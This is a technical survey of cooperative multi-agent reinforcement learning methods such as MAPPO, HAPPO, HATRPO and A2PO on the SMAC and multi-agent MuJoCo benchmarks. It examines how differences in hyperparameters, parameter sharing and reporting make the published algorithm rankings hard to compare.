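# Fairness and reproducibility of comparisons among multi-agent policy-gradient methods on SMAC and multi-agent MuJoCo

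## The algorithms, the two benchmarks and the disputed rankings

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. The agents may be soldiers in a computer game, robots in a swarm, or the legs of one robot. Many of the algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's behaviour to increase expected reward. Researchers often rank these methods by scores on two benchmarks, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and multi-agent MuJoCo (MAMuJoCo).

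A score depends on both the algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are numbers, such as the learning rate, that an experimenter fixes before training. Papers that compare the same algorithms on the same tasks have reported different rankings, and the choice of hyperparameters is one of the main suspected causes.

### Learning from one shared reward

At each time step, every agent receives its own observation, which usually shows only part of the environment's state, and picks an action. The combined actions move the environment to its next state and produce a reward, a single number shared by the whole team. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards counting slightly less.

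Agents that learn as a team with a shared reward face two difficulties. If five soldiers win a battle, the reward does not show which of them fought well, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. All the agents are also learning at once, so an action that worked earlier may fail after teammates change their behavior.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. In the methods discussed here, the policy is a neural network called the actor. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. An action's advantage is the reward it leads to minus the critic's estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

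The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actors will never have. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that the critic can legitimately use central information as long as the policies do not rely on it. In SMAC, for instance, a critic can receive the position and health of every unit on the map, while each actor receives only what is in its own unit's field of view.

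This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places it between methods that centralise both training and execution and those that centralise neither, and describes it as the most common of the three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a design principle and lists five algorithms that follow it, including QMIX and MAPPO.

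Another common design choice is parameter sharing, which means using one policy network for all the agents instead of a separate network for each. This is efficient because every agent's experience trains the same network, but it forces agents with the same input to behave alike.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if the first half all pick one number and the second half all pick the other. Agents with separate policies can succeed every time, but agents with a shared policy can do no better than each flipping a fair coin. With n agents, that succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is half the time with two agents and one time in 32 with six.

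The usual fix is to add each agent's identity to its input, so that one network can produce different behaviour for different agents. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) accepts that this helps but argues that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other's learning.

### SMAC: small battles scored by win rate

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built SMAC (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019) because most papers at the time tested their algorithms on one-off toy problems. SMAC is a set of 22 fixed battle scenarios, or maps, in the strategy game StarCraft II, without the game's economy or base building. A separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

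The running example for SMAC is the map 5m_vs_6m, in which five Marines (basic infantry with guns) fight six. Each of the five agents observes units within a radius of 9 and can shoot enemies within a radius of 6. It has twelve actions: move in one of four directions, attack one of the six enemies, stop, or do nothing, which is only available to dead agents. To win while outnumbered, the Marines have to position themselves well and concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, without wasting shots on an enemy that is already about to die.

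During training, the default reward counts damage dealt and received, kills, and victory. Papers report the win rate, which is the percentage of test battles in which the team destroys the enemy before time runs out.

The maps' difficulty grades reflect how one algorithm performed with one configuration in 2019. Samvelyan and colleagues ran QMIX, then a leading algorithm, for 10 million steps on every map. They labelled a map "easy" if QMIX's median win rate exceeded 95%, "hard" if QMIX made progress without solving it, and "super hard" if QMIX made almost no progress, as happened on five maps. They also noted that adjusting hyperparameters for each map might well give better results.

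On 5m_vs_6m, a hard map, QMIX's median win rate over 12 training runs was 58%, but individual runs ended anywhere between 25% and 91%. Runs differ because they start from different random seeds. With a spread this wide, the result of a comparison based on three or four runs could depend largely on which seeds were used.

### MAMuJoCo: one robot, several controllers

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second benchmark, multi-agent MuJoCo. It adapts a standard set of single-robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo by dividing each robot's joints among several agents. Each task's name gives the number of agents and then the number of joints per agent. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motorised joints, comes as "2x3" (two agents, each controlling the three joints of one leg) and as "6x1" (six agents, each controlling one joint).

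The running example here is HalfCheetah 2x3. At every time step each agent outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, one for each of its motors. The team reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor commands. An agent always observes its own joints, and a setting determines how much farther along the body it can observe. Neither agent can run alone. In videos of trained agents, Zhong and colleagues saw the two legs striking the ground alternately, and each leg's movement made sense only in combination with the other's.

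The score is the episode return, the total reward collected in one attempt. Returns are harder to interpret than win rates. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so a reader can tell when an algorithm has finished a map, but a return has no obvious ceiling. Its scale also changes from robot to robot, so a lead of 500 points might be large on one and trivial on another.

The benchmarks also differ in their actions, which come from a short list for a SMAC unit such as a Marine and from a continuous range for an agent controlling a leg in multi-agent MuJoCo. Some algorithms therefore cannot be used on both benchmarks, and there is little reason to expect hyperparameters that suit one to suit the other.

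### The algorithms

QMIX, a value-based method, is the usual rival from outside the policy-gradient family. It learns a score for each action of each agent rather than adjusting a policy directly, and a mixing network combines the agents' scores into an estimate for the team. This estimate never falls when an agent's score rises, so if each agent picks its highest-scoring action, their combined choice also maximizes the team's estimate. Finding the highest score requires a list of actions to search, so QMIX fits SMAC but not MAMuJoCo. Peng and colleagues had to build a modified version for their robots.

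Most of the policy-gradient methods in dispute descend from Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a popular single-agent algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and improves the policy on it, using a technique called clipping to remove the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion.

**IPPO** (independent PPO) applies PPO to each agent separately, with a critic that receives only that agent's local observation. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on SMAC with agents that shared network parameters but not observations.

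**MAPPO** (multi-agent PPO) is IPPO with a critic that receives global information; the actors are unchanged. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2022) defines the two methods by this difference. In that paper, agents of the same type share parameters by default.

**HAPPO** (heterogeneous-agent PPO), from Kuba and colleagues, updates agents one after another in random order, whereas IPPO and MAPPO update them all at once. Each agent's update accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. HAPPO also gives every agent its own network.

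**HATRPO** comes from the same paper and uses the same one-at-a-time scheme. It replaces clipping with a hard limit on the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between an agent's old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit comes from TRPO, an older single-agent method that PPO was designed to approximate with less computation.

**A2PO** (agent-by-agent policy optimisation) is a later sequential method. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) objected in *Order Matters* that one agent's update in HAPPO can still undo the gains from earlier agents' updates. A2PO corrects the advantage estimates before each agent's update to account for the policies that have already changed. It chooses the order of updates partly by which agent seems to have the most to gain.

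A small game in Kuba and colleagues' paper shows the reason for taking turns. Two agents each choose a number, and the reward is the product of the two. Agent 1's choices centre on −0.25 and agent 2's on 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The KL limit in the example lets each agent move its centre by at most 1.

If both agents update at once, agent 1 moves up to 0.75, assuming that agent 2 stays positive, and agent 2 moves down to −0.75, assuming that agent 1 stays negative. The expected reward falls to about −0.56. If they take turns, agent 1 moves to 0.75 as before, but agent 2 responds to the new value and moves up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

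The example is persuasive, but it depends on the step size. If each agent had moved by only 0.1, the simultaneous update would also have raised the reward, from −0.0625 to −0.0225. Taking turns would still have an advantage, because repeated small simultaneous steps from this starting point would stall near zero. Zhong and colleagues present a version of the same game and note that the harm from simultaneous updates appears with a large learning rate. How much sequential updating helps therefore depends partly on hyperparameters.

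### The rankings in dispute

**PPO against QMIX on SMAC.** In 2019 policy-gradient methods looked weak on SMAC. COMA, the only one that Samvelyan and colleagues tested, won no battles on 5m_vs_6m. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then found that IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps, and Yu and colleagues claimed more broadly that IPPO and MAPPO perform at least as well as QMIX on most maps.

On 5m_vs_6m, Yu and colleagues measured median win rates of 87.5% for IPPO, 89.1% and 88.3% for two versions of MAPPO with different critic inputs, and 75.8% for QMIX. On the super-hard map 6h_vs_8z, IPPO reached 84.4% and QMIX 9.4%. On MMM2, another super-hard map, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point.

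To make the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX themselves, with a search as large as the one they used for their own methods. QMIX improved on its 2019 results, from 58% to 75.8% on the map 5m_vs_6m and from 0% to 84.4% on the map corridor. The code and the scoring method also differed between the two papers, so tuning may not explain all of the improvement, but such large differences between results for the same algorithm make it hard to rank.

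**Local and centralised critics.** Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that IPPO, which uses a local critic, outperformed MAPPO, which uses a centralised one. IPPO scored 80% on corridor and MAPPO scored 0%. On 6h_vs_8z, the scores were 60% and roughly 9%. Earlier work on SMAC had suggested that centralised critics do better, as one might expect given that they have more information.

These MAPPO figures came from an anonymous manuscript of September 2020, so the comparison was between one team's IPPO and another team's MAPPO. In its own test, the IPPO team replaced IPPO's local critic with one that had full state information, and performance again dropped substantially on several hard maps.

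Yu and colleagues then reported win rates on the corridor map of 100% and 98.4% for MAPPO and 98.4% for IPPO, and described the two methods as "highly similar" across SMAC. The centralised critic helped in Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8. In the published results, then, the centralised critic hurts, makes little difference or helps, depending on the paper and the game.

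**Sequential versus simultaneous updates.** Kuba and colleagues state in their abstract that HATRPO and HAPPO significantly outperform IPPO and MAPPO "on all tested tasks". But on the three SMAC maps they tried, HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate, and they concluded that SMAC was too easy to separate the three methods. The evidence for sequential updates comes from MAMuJoCo, where HATRPO and HAPPO both finished ahead in every scenario and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents.

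That comparison is confounded because HAPPO and HATRPO used a separate network for each agent, while IPPO and MAPPO used one network shared by all agents. Sharing a network could also explain why the gap grows with the number of agents.

Two years later, Zhong and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the earlier one, found that MAPPO trailed HAPPO "by not very large margins" on five MAMuJoCo tasks. MAPPO, again with a shared network, failed completely on a sixth task, which splits control of a humanoid robot among 17 agents.

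Wang and colleagues instead shared parameters in every policy-gradient method they compared on SMAC, and in none on MAMuJoCo. With sharing, HAPPO averaged 81.9% over nine SMAC maps, below MAPPO's 88.7%. A2PO had the highest average, 96.9%. Two maps pulled down HAPPO's average. It scored 51.6% on MMM2, against MAPPO's 90.6%, and 37.5% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, against MAPPO's 82.8%.

The published medians for 5m_vs_6m show how thin some of these margins are:

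| Source | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 58 | – | – | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 75.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 / 88.3 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 75.8 | – | 84.4 | 87.5 | 90.6 |

In Wang and colleagues' row, HAPPO leads MAPPO by 3.1 points and A2PO leads it by about 6. But MAPPO scores 4 to 5 points higher in the row above, from Yu and colleagues. HAPPO's 87.5% is below that score, and A2PO's lead over it is less than 2 points.

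Wang and colleagues' QMIX medians match those of Yu and colleagues to the decimal on all nine maps. Wang and colleagues almost certainly reused the older numbers, so the match isn't a successful replication either.

Training length also affects the scores. When Yu and colleagues stopped MAPPO early to match the number of steps used for another method's published results, its win rate on 5m_vs_6m was 65.6% instead of 89.1%. That gap is far larger than any difference between MAPPO and HAPPO in the table.

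### What one comparison can establish

Suppose an experimenter trains MAPPO and HAPPO on HalfCheetah 2x3 with the same learning rate, clipping threshold and batch size, and HAPPO gets the higher return. The comparison may still be unfair, because MAPPO might have won with half the learning rate. We can't tell from these two returns whether HAPPO is ahead at every sensible setting or only at this one. In the number-choosing game, simultaneous updating makes things much worse with steps of 1 but improves them with steps of 0.1, so someone who tried only the larger step would wrongly conclude that the method fails in general.

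Giving each algorithm its own settings does not automatically make a comparison fair. If the experimenter tried thirty configurations of HAPPO but took MAPPO's settings from an earlier paper that used a different robot, part of HAPPO's lead may come from the extra tuning. Someone who has time for only a few attempts at training a walking robot may also care less about a method's best possible score than about how badly it does when the settings are slightly off.

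So if method A beats method B at one setting, what has anyone learned about A and B?

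## What learning rate, clipping threshold, KL limit and batch size do in each algorithm

Comparing two algorithms at the same hyperparameter values is informative if those values have the same effect in both. The learning rate, clipping threshold, KL limit and batch size often have different effects because the algorithms use them differently in their update rules. The same value can allow a small policy change in one method and a large change in another, and one method doesn't use one of the four at all.

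### The update rules

PPO works with a probability ratio, r. This is the probability of an action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Suppose a Marine on 5m_vs_6m had a 20% chance of shooting at a certain enemy, and took the shot. If training has since raised that chance to 22%, the ratio is 1.1. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the batch average of

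min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage, ε is the clipping threshold, and "clip" moves any ratio outside the interval to its nearest end. Take ε = 0.2 and a shot that turned out well, so that A is positive. The objective rises until the chance of shooting reaches 24%, then goes flat. For a shot that turned out badly, it goes flat below 16%. The "min" covers the awkward case in which training has made a good action less likely. There the objective keeps its slope, so later steps can repair the damage.

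An optimiser, usually Adam, maximises this objective in small steps whose size depends on the learning rate, and it normally makes several epochs (passes) over the batch. At the first step every ratio equals 1, so clipping does nothing. A single epoch over an undivided batch consists of only that step, so ε has no effect.

TRPO maximises the average of r × A without clipping, subject to a limit: the average KL divergence between the old and new policies must not exceed δ. It approximates the objective by its gradient g and the divergence by a curvature matrix H, which gives a formula for the new parameters:

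new = old + αʲ × √( 2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g) ) × H⁻¹g

The last factor, H⁻¹g, is the direction of the step. The square root sets the length so that the estimated divergence equals δ. This length is proportional to the square root of δ, so quadrupling δ doubles the step. The factor αʲ starts at 1, and the algorithm shrinks it if the full step does not improve the objective enough on the collected data.

IPPO and MAPPO apply PPO's clipped objective to each agent's own ratio and add up the results. HAPPO changes what the ratio multiplies. For the agent whose turn comes m-th, Kuba and colleagues replace the advantage A with

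M = A × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ₋₁

where the ratios belong to the agents that have already had their turn. On HalfCheetah 2x3, say the back leg goes first, and at some time step the advantage was 10. If the back leg's update made its own action half as likely, the front leg trains on M = 5. If the update made that action 1.2 times as likely, the front leg trains on 12. This reweights the old batch so that it resembles data from a robot whose back leg already has its new policy. Under MAPPO both legs would train on 10. HATRPO uses the same M inside TRPO's rule, and each agent gets its own limit δ.

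### Learning rate

TRPO's step formula contains no learning rate, and neither does HATRPO's actor update. Kuba and colleagues' lists of settings show a slash in place of HATRPO's actor learning rate, though its critic has one. If a paper says it gave "all methods the same learning rate", this can be true only of the critics, or of the actors other than HATRPO's. Trying ten actor learning rates for every method tunes MAPPO and HAPPO but not HATRPO, unless the experimenter also searches over HATRPO's KL limit, δ.

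The same actor learning rate can have different effects in MAPPO and HAPPO because it scales the step in the network's parameters, and steps of the same size can barely change one policy but drastically change another. Parameter sharing adds to the difference. When 17 MAPPO agents share one network, each optimiser step changes all 17 policies, and the agents' gradients partly cancel where they point in opposing directions. In HAPPO, each step changes one agent's policy using only that agent's gradient.

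Sequential methods have another problem when their agents share a network. If five agents each train for ten epochs in turn, the shared network goes through fifty passes per batch, compared with ten in MAPPO. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the number of epochs by the number of agents in the shared version of A2PO, so with five agents, ten epochs become two per agent. To save time on large teams, they also let agents update in blocks, for instance ten agents in three blocks. The number of blocks is another setting to tune, which MAPPO doesn't have.

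Clipping and lowering the learning rate are not interchangeable. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried a lower learning rate without clipping on SMAC, and it did not reproduce the benefit of clipping.

### Clipping threshold

IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO apply the clipping threshold ε to each agent's probability ratio separately, but the team's behaviour depends on all the agents' policies. Agents pick their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the joint ratio is the product of the individual ratios. With 17 agents and ε = 0.2, the joint ratio can nominally fall to 0.8¹⁷, about 0.02, or rise to 1.2¹⁷, about 22.

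| Agents | Joint ratio at ε = 0.05 | Joint ratio at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.64 to 1.44 |
| 6 | 0.74 to 1.34 | 0.26 to 2.99 |
| 17 | 0.42 to 2.29 | 0.02 to 22.2 |

These are extremes, and the 17 ratios will rarely all be at the same end. But they don't move independently, because every agent in MAPPO trains on the same advantage at a given time step. A joint action that went well therefore raises all 17 probabilities together.

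The ranges are also only nominal, because clipping does not bound the ratio. As Zhong and colleagues put it, clipping "removes the incentive" for large updates. Once a good action's ratio passes 1 + ε, that sample stops contributing to the gradient. But the step that took the ratio past the threshold may have overshot it, and the other samples in the batch keep changing the same network. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, recorded the ratios while training five agents on the SMAC map 2s3z. With ε = 0.1 some ratios exceeded 1.2, and with ε = 0.3 some reached 1.6. The overshoot grew with the number of epochs. Five ratios of 1.1 multiply to 1.6, and five of 1.2 multiply to 2.5, so a modest overshoot per agent can produce a large change in the joint ratio. Because of this overshoot, ε has to be interpreted together with the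 learning rate and the number of epochs.

In HAPPO, unlike in MAPPO, ε also affects how noisy the later agents' training signal is. The ratios of earlier agents go into M, which HAPPO does not clip. For the last of 17 agents, M multiplies the advantage by 16 ratios, whose product nominally ranges from 0.03 to 18 at ε = 0.2 and from 0.44 to 2.2 at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.2, a few time steps with very large multipliers can dominate that agent's update. Someone who copies ε from a MAPPO paper into HAPPO is therefore also choosing this noise level, perhaps without noticing.

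Sun and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that ε should shrink as the team grows. If an agent's ratio stays between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, its policy changes by at most ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any set of actions. To keep the team's total change within a fixed limit, each of N agents may use one Nth of that limit. Two agents at ε = 0.2 have a total limit of 0.4, and seventeen agents would need ε of about 0.024 to stay within it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a very small ε makes each update too small to improve the policy much.

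Another option, which Sun and colleagues call joint-ratio PPO, is to clip the product of all the agents' probability ratios. This makes ε = 0.2 a much tighter limit. If 17 agents share the allowance equally, each can raise its action's probability by only 1.1% before the product reaches 1.2, whereas separate clipping would allow each agent 20%. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping at equal values of ε on maps with 10 and 27 agents, and joint clipping did better. They suggest that dividing the total evenly between agents may be a poor choice. A simpler explanation is that the same ε restrains each agent more under joint clipping. At ε = 0.1 with 27 agents, joint clipping allows each agent about 0.35% and separate clipping allows 10%, and according to their own theory, less change per agent is better on large teams. A fairer test would have compared the two methods with the best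 ε for each.

A2PO first clips the product of the earlier agents' ratios to within ε/2 of 1, then multiplies it by the current agent's ratio and clips the result to within ε of 1. Agents updated earlier also get a smaller ε. With a base value of 0.2 and Wang and colleagues' usual schedule, ε is 0.15 for the first leg updated in HalfCheetah 2x3 and 0.2 for the second. If the first leg's ratio ends at 1.1 on a good action, the objective stops rewarding increases in the second leg's ratio at 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. In HAPPO, it would stop at 1.2 whatever the first leg's ratio.

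Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' IPPO also uses ε to limit how far the critic's estimate moves from its old value. That limit is in units of reward, so its strictness depends on how the environment scales its rewards. Sun and colleagues' IPPO doesn't clip the critic, so "IPPO, ε = 0.2" can refer to different algorithms in different papers.

When a MAMuJoCo agent controls several joints, its ratio depends on how the code combines the joints' probabilities. In their equations, Zhong and colleagues use the probability of the agent's whole action. If the joints' commands are drawn independently, this probability is the product of one term per joint, and so is the ratio. Wang and colleagues instead average the joints' probabilities when they compute the ratio.

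Suppose an update makes the chosen command of each motor in a three-motor leg 10% more likely. Multiplying the three probability ratios gives 1.33, which exceeds a clipping threshold of 1.2, so this time step stops raising the probabilities further. Averaging the ratios gives 1.1, so the time step can still raise them. At this threshold (ε = 0.2), the three probabilities can each rise by about 6% before clipping if the ratios are multiplied, and by 20% if they are averaged.

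The choice between multiplication and averaging also affects how the clipping limit changes with the number of agents controlling HalfCheetah's six motors. With multiplication at ε = 0.2, the whole robot's joint ratio can nominally reach 1.44 with two agents and 2.99 with six. With averaging, it can reach 2.99 in both cases. With multiplication, one method may therefore gain on another as the number of agents rises partly because the same ε allows a larger joint ratio.

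### KL limit

When agents act independently, the KL divergence between the team's old and new joint policies at any given state is the sum of the agents' own divergences. If HATRPO allows each agent δ = 0.0001, the total can reach 0.0002 for a team of two and 0.0017 for a team of 17. An earlier multi-agent version of TRPO, by Hepeng Li and Haibo He, divided δ by the number of agents to keep the total fixed. Kuba and colleagues object that this fails to consider large teams, presumably because each agent's share becomes tiny. Both choices are defensible, but the same reported δ allows a 17-agent team 17 times as much total divergence under HATRPO as under Li and He's method.

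For a continuous action, the KL limit δ determines how far the policy can move in one update. If a single motor's commands follow a Gaussian distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, moving the mean by d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), so the mean can move at most σ√(2δ) per update. That is 0.014σ for δ = 0.0001 and 0.14σ for δ = 0.01. Searching δ over a factor of 100 therefore varies the maximum step size by only a factor of 10, whereas searching the learning rate over a factor of 100 varies the step size by roughly 100, even though the two searches look equally thorough on paper.

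An agent with three motors must divide its KL limit δ among them. At δ = 0.0001, it can shift each motor's mean action by 0.008σ if it shifts all three equally, whereas an agent with one motor can shift its mean action by 0.014σ. The six-agent HalfCheetah can therefore shift every joint's mean action about 1.7 times as far per update as the two-agent version, even though the robot and δ are the same.

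There is no fixed conversion between the KL limit δ and the clipping threshold ε. Suppose training makes one of a Marine's actions 1.2 times as likely and scales the others down in proportion. With ε = 0.2, this change is at the edge of PPO's permitted range, whatever the action's starting probability. But the KL divergence is about 0.02 if the action started at 50% and about 0.0002 if it started at 1%, so the first change is large by HATRPO's measure and the second is negligible. Experimenters therefore can't calculate equivalent limits for HAPPO and HATRPO, and have to search for each separately.

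### Batch size

Batch size is measured in environment steps, and each step yields one sample per agent, so a batch of 4,000 steps with n agents holds 4,000 × n samples. MAPPO with a shared network trains that network on all of them, while HAPPO trains a separate network for each agent on that agent's 4,000 samples. On the 17-agent humanoid, MAPPO's shared network therefore trains on 68,000 samples per batch, 17 times as many as each HAPPO network.

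MAPPO's shared network gets less than 17 times as much information as each HAPPO network. The 17 samples from one time step come from the same moment in the simulation and, in MAPPO, have the same advantage, so the batch still has only 4,000 separate advantage estimates. The shared network also has more to learn, since it must produce 17 different behaviours. Even so, HAPPO's networks may well need a larger batch than MAPPO's, and fixing the batch at 4,000 time steps for both could favour either method. The difference in sample count comes from parameter sharing, not from updating agents in turn, since MAPPO with separate networks would also have 4,000 samples for each.

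Two batches of 4,000 steps can also contain different kinds of data. On MAMuJoCo, Kuba and colleagues collect each batch from four parallel environments, with 1,000 steps in each. Forty environments with 100 steps in each would give the same total, but in shorter fragments, so the advantage estimates would depend more on the critic's predictions of the return after each fragment ends.

For a fixed length of training, batch size also sets the number of updates. Ten million steps in batches of 4,000 make 2,500 updates. HATRPO takes one step per agent per batch, so at δ = 0.0001 the mean action for a single motor can move at most 2,500 × 0.014σ, or about 35σ, over the whole run. Doubling the batch size halves that distance, and restoring it would take a δ four times as large, so a δ tuned at one batch size isn't tuned for another. PPO-type methods can take more optimiser steps from each batch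 by using extra epochs or smaller mini-batches.

### Can theory settle the ranking?

The trouble with settings would matter less if a proof showed that one update rule is better than another. Kuba and colleagues offer a result that looks close to this. They prove that an idealised version of HATRPO and HAPPO improves monotonically, meaning the team's expected return never falls from one update to the next, and they argue that MAPPO lacks this property.

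The proof bounds the new return from below:

new return ≥ old return + sum over agents of (L − C × D)

Here L is an agent's estimated gain, given the changes that earlier agents have made, and D is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies at any state. The penalty constant is C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and max|A| is the largest absolute advantage. An agent that keeps its old policy adds zero to the sum, so if each agent in turn picks the policy that maximizes L − C × D, no term can be negative and the return cannot fall.

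The difficulty is that C is large. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, it equals 39,600 × max|A|. If the first agent changes its policy by a divergence of 0.0001 at every state, the penalty is 3.96 × max|A|. A standard inequality that limits how much a small divergence can alter an average caps the estimated gain at about 1.41 × max|A|, so no change of that size can pass the test. The agent could pass only if it kept its divergence below about 0.000013.

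Training with the penalty used in the proof would be too slow in practice, so HATRPO replaces it with a limit, δ, on the KL divergence. This limit applies to the average divergence over sampled states, whereas the proof uses the maximum over all states. Kuba and colleagues fairly describe δ as a threshold hyperparameter, since the proof gives a reason to limit the size of an update, but the experimenter has to find the value of δ by trial.

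Wang and colleagues express the guarantees of several methods in a common form, as an error allowance that the estimated gain must exceed before improvement is certain. For two agents at γ = 0.99, their formulas give the following allowances, in multiples of max|A|, when each agent's policy changes by a total variation distance of 0.01 or 0.001. CoPPO (coordinated PPO) updates all agents at once but uses their joint ratio. The A2PO row covers the case where the method corrects the advantages perfectly.

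| | Change of 0.01 each | Change of 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible estimated gain | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Allowance, MAPPO | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Allowance, HAPPO and CoPPO | 5.3 | 0.13 |
| Allowance, A2PO | 4.6 | 0.10 |

At the larger policy change, 0.01 per agent, no method has a guarantee of improvement. At the smaller one, HAPPO, CoPPO and A2PO can have a guarantee, but MAPPO cannot, because its error allowance shrinks in proportion to the gain and stays twice as large as the gain however small the update. This real theoretical difference comes from accounting for teammates' changes rather than from updating agents one at a time, since CoPPO updates them simultaneously and has the same allowance as HAPPO. However, a clipping threshold of ε = 0.2 nominally permits a change of 0.2 per agent, twenty times the larger change considered here. A tighter worst-case bound in a range that nobody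 uses is weak evidence about which method will perform best on HalfCheetah. For the same reason, A2PO's tighter allowance is weak evidence that it will outperform HAPPO.

Sun and colleagues dispute the claim that IPPO and MAPPO have no guarantee of improvement, and prove a bound for separate ratios. The bound is valid, but it doesn't give MAPPO the guarantee they suggest. Their penalty, like the one in Wang and colleagues' MAPPO row, is proportional to the total change in policy. The largest possible gain is too, and at γ = 0.99 the penalty is 99 × N times that gain, or 495 times with five agents. The bound therefore can't guarantee an improvement, however small the update. The rule that ε should shrink with team size is still sensible, simply because many small changes add up.

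Sun and colleagues also address the other disputed ranking, IPPO against MAPPO. They show that if both critics are trained to convergence, the local critic's estimate equals the central critic's estimate averaged over everything the agent cannot see, and the two methods then optimise equivalent objectives. In a real run, the policies keep changing and the critics never fully converge. Sun and colleagues accept that central information may make the critic easier to train and that a central critic can also make the policy's gradient noisier, a trade-off that theory also leaves open.

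Like the number-choosing game, a second counterexample to simultaneous updates, from Zhong and colleagues, depends on step size. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if the choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose both agents currently choose 0 with probability 0.7, which earns 0.75 on average. Each agent's best reply is then to always choose 1. If both switch fully at once, the team earns −1, the worst possible result. With PPO's clipping at ε = 0.2, however, each agent raises its probability of choosing 1 only from 0.30 to 0.36, and the average reward rises to 0.79. Sequential updates still lead to a better final result, because after one agent switches to 1, the other settles on 0 and the team earns 2. Simultaneous learners whose policies stay identical can never average more than 0.8. The example therefore supports sequential updates, but the collapse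 it illustrates does not occur at an ordinary clipping threshold.

Zhong and colleagues reply to the complaint about the penalty constant C with a later theory, heterogeneous-agent mirror learning (HAML), which doesn't need it. HAML covers any method in which agents update one at a time in random order, each maximising its expected advantage, given its predecessors' updates, minus a penalty called the drift. The drift must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero at the agent's current policy. The method may also restrict each agent to a neighbourhood of that policy. Every such method improves monotonically, and its returns converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing alone.

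HATRPO fits the framework with a drift of zero and the KL limit as its neighbourhood. HAPPO fits because its clipped objective equals the ordinary expected advantage minus the amount that clipping removes. That amount is a valid drift because it is never negative, and it is zero for any policy close enough to the current one that no ratio has reached the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers the clipping rule and the KL limit themselves, whereas the 2021 proof covered only a penalised algorithm from which both were derived.

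However, the theorem doesn't help anyone choose a setting, because it holds for all positive ε and δ and doesn't specify how much each update gains or how many updates are necessary. It also covers HAA2C, a sequential method from the same paper with no drift and no neighbourhood, whose agents may in theory jump to any policy. Since the guarantee is the same with no restriction as with a δ of 0.0001, it can't explain any difference in how well the two work in practice.

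The convergence result is also limited because a Nash equilibrium can earn less than the best joint policy. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. Two methods could therefore both satisfy the theorem while one earns 2 and the other earns 1.

The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state, has exact advantages, and finds the true maximum at each turn. In practice, agents on SMAC see only part of the map, a critic that is still learning estimates the advantages, and each maximisation is a few gradient steps on one batch. Under those conditions a HAPPO update can lower the return, and how often this happens depends on the learning rate, ε, the number of epochs and the batch size.

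## What papers report: published settings and surveys of the literature

Theory gives no values for ε, δ or the learning rate, so experimenters find them by trial and report their final choices, usually in an appendix. Such a list is good evidence of what a team did, but it only weakly supports conclusions about which algorithm is better, because it omits the scores for the values the team rejected.

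### Four methods on SMAC

Yu and colleagues report SMAC settings for MAPPO on 22 maps. Zhong and colleagues report settings for HAPPO and HATRPO on 10 maps, and Wang and colleagues report settings for A2PO on 12.

| | MAPPO | HAPPO | HATRPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | none | no value given |
| Critic learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005, or 0.001 on one map | no value given |
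| Epochs | 5, 10 or 15 | 5, or 10 on one map | 5 (critic) | 5, 8, 10, 12 or 15 |
| Clipping threshold ε | 0.2, or 0.05 on three maps | 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.2 (critic) | 0.2, or 0.05 on three maps |
| KL limit δ | none | none | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.06 | none |
| Batch size (environment steps) | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | as MAPPO |
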